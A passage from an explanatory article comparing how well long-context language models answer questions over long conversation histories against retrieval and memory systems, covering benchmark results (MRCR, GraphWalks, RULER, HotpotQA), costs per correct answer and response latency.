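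A second experiment separates total input length from the amount of text the model has to work through. GPT-4.1 received 128,000-token logs in two formats, one with many short tool outputs and one with fewer but much longer ones. For each type of question, the researchers calculated how many tokens a reader would have to cover to gather the evidence.

| Tool outputs | Question about | Tokens to cover | Accuracy |
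|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Feedback on guesses | 536 | 68.2% |
| Short | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Short | Tool outputs | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Long | Tool outputs | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy was highest on logs where much of the space was taken up by large tool outputs that were irrelevant to the question. GPT-4.1 evidently found it easier to skip a few large blocks of irrelevant text than to follow the feedback through hundreds of short rounds. The questions differ between rows, so the number of tokens to cover may not be the only cause of the differences in accuracy, but total length can't explain any of them.

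Differences between models were just as large. At a million tokens, GPT-4.1 averaged less than 30% and Gemini 2.5 Flash less than 40%, while xAI's Grok 4.1 stayed above 50% even at 2 million.

### One step or several

The question-answering tests by Dhara and Sheth show how accuracy loss varies with the task when the models stay the same. Dhara and Sheth write in their abstract that accuracy fell nearly twice as much on HotpotQA, which has multi-step questions, as on the single-fact SQuAD. But in their results, the loss on HotpotQA was about four times as large for gpt-4.1 and about ten times as large for gpt-4.1-mini.

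When the input grew eightfold, gpt-4.1 kept 90% of its starting accuracy on SQuAD and 53% on HotpotQA. That is much more than one suggested explanation predicts. It assumes that attention spreads evenly over the input, so the evidence receives a share equal to its length divided by the total length. The probability of answering a question that needs k successful steps is then proportional to that share to the power of k. Accuracy should therefore have dropped to an eighth of its starting value on one-step questions (SQuAD) and to a sixty-fourth on two-step questions (HotpotQA).

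Attention is not spread evenly. Compounding errors could still explain part of the loss on HotpotQA, but not all of it. If each step keeps 90% of its reliability, as on SQuAD, two steps should keep 81%. The loss on HotpotQA was much larger than that, and well over half of it came when the input only doubled, from 256 to 512 tokens. Another possible cause is that some HotpotQA inputs lacked part of their evidence from the start. A model might guess well from incomplete evidence on its own, but not when other passages surround it.

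A standalone model is therefore most likely to match or beat retrieval when the question has one step or the facts are explicit. Questions with several steps are harder for both, since a search is also less likely to find everything needed. In the Salesforce tests, when questions required six facts instead of one, Mem0 lost 36 points, while the model given the full history lost about one.

### What the extra accuracy costs

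Price also affects the point at which retrieval becomes the better choice. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both models at $8 per million input tokens. At that price, a history of 100,000 tokens costs 80 cents per question and one of a million tokens costs $8, while five retrieved exchanges of PrefEval length would cost 1.4 cents.

If the full history is right 23 percentage points more often than the memory system, as it was against Mem0 on single facts after 300 conversations, each additional correct answer costs about $3.40 with the shorter history and about $35 with the longer one. Most people wouldn't pay $35 for a better restaurant recommendation, but a hospital might pay it to catch an allergy it would otherwise miss. Prompt caching lowers these costs when a user asks several questions in a row. If retrieval is as accurate as the full history,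 as plain RAG roughly was with Llama on BEAM, the full history costs more without producing more correct answers.

Waiting times are changing too. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (December 2, 2026) reports a wait of 10 seconds for the first token of the answer with a million-token input, and 45 seconds with 4 million tokens. In the Salesforce tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro took more than 80 seconds with 300 conversations. The 30- and 150-conversation marks reflect 2025 prices and speeds.

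### Long-input scores of newer models

Most of the models in these comparisons are at least a year old. Developers of newer models often report results on two tests, MRCR and GraphWalks. In MRCR, the user makes the same request several times in a long conversation, and the model has to reproduce one particular reply. For example, if the user asks for a poem about rain eight times, the model might have to repeat the third poem. GraphWalks lists the connections in a network whose nodes are named with random codes. The model has to find either all nodes reachable from a starting node in a given number of steps (breadth-first search) or all nodes that lead directly to a given node (its parents).

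| Model | MRCR v2, 256K tokens | MRCR v2, 1M tokens | GraphWalks, breadth-first, 256K to 1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | 18.5% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 78.3% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 32.2% | |
| GPT-5.4 | | | 21.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | | 80.0% |

The Sonnet score comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*, which also reports 76% for Opus 4.6 at the same length. The other MRCR scores are from All Things How, and the GraphWalks scores are from *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of Anthropic's documentation for that model. R&D World reports 26.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on MRCR and warns that older scores are difficult to compare because Google has moved to the harder version with eight requests.

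Progress has been fast but uneven. Opus 4.7 scored less than half as high as its predecessor at a million tokens, though it improved on most of the coding tests in the same comparison. On the easier GraphWalks parent-finding task, Mythos Preview reached 97.7%, according to *Section 6* of the online summary. Agentpedia, a site for developers, lists 97.5 for Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, at a million tokens and 83.3 for Opus 4.8.

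These scores are weak evidence of how models handle off-topic dialogue. GraphWalks contains no dialogue, and every line has the same form as the evidence. MRCR uses a conversation, but it is hard because the model must tell identical requests apart and count them, as when a user asks for the third of eight restaurant lists. That task differs from recommending one restaurant to a vegan user after hundreds of turns about a boiler.

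Arjmandi's cuts support this reading, because he applied them to both tests with inputs of up to about 200,000 tokens. On MRCR he kept all the identical requests and their replies and removed only other turns. Cutting the conversation to a quarter of its length this way did not help the larger models. Opus 4.7 scored 6 points lower, which is within the noise for 50 samples, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 11 points lower, so the other turns had probably caused few of their errors. Haiku 4.5 scored 20 points higher, which suggests that the other turns can lower a small model's accuracy, though the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

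On GraphWalks, removing irrelevant connections changed the scores of Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.5 by no more than 4 points. All three scored between 0.66 and 0.71, both with the full list of connections and with a quarter of it. A low GraphWalks score at these lengths therefore doesn't show that irrelevant text distracted the model. Because the three models scored so similarly, they may have hit a common obstacle unrelated to distractor text, possibly the 4,096-token limit on each reply, which could have cut off the longer searches.

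Some independent tests are closer to a dialogue. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) is a public comparison set up at Stanford because developers had been choosing their own tests and there was no comprehensive one. Besides MRCR, it includes the RULER collection's versions of SQuAD and HotpotQA, along with questions and summaries from another long-input benchmark. The SQuAD and HotpotQA tests ask ordinary questions whose answers are somewhere in a long input, as a user's question about an earlier conversation would.

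Subquadratic reports that its Savant model scores 92.6% overall on RULER at 4 million tokens, about forty times the length of the longest PrefEval dialogues. RULER mostly tests search, so the score mainly shows that a model can find things in an input of that size. Savant uses sparse attention, in which each token draws on only part of the input. The model has to select that part and, like an external search, could leave out a turn that looks irrelevant.

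Models with long context windows are also starting to work more like memory systems. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its output by using its own notes. A task of several million tokens exceeds Anthropic's context windows, so what the model remembers of the early part depends on what it or the surrounding software wrote down.
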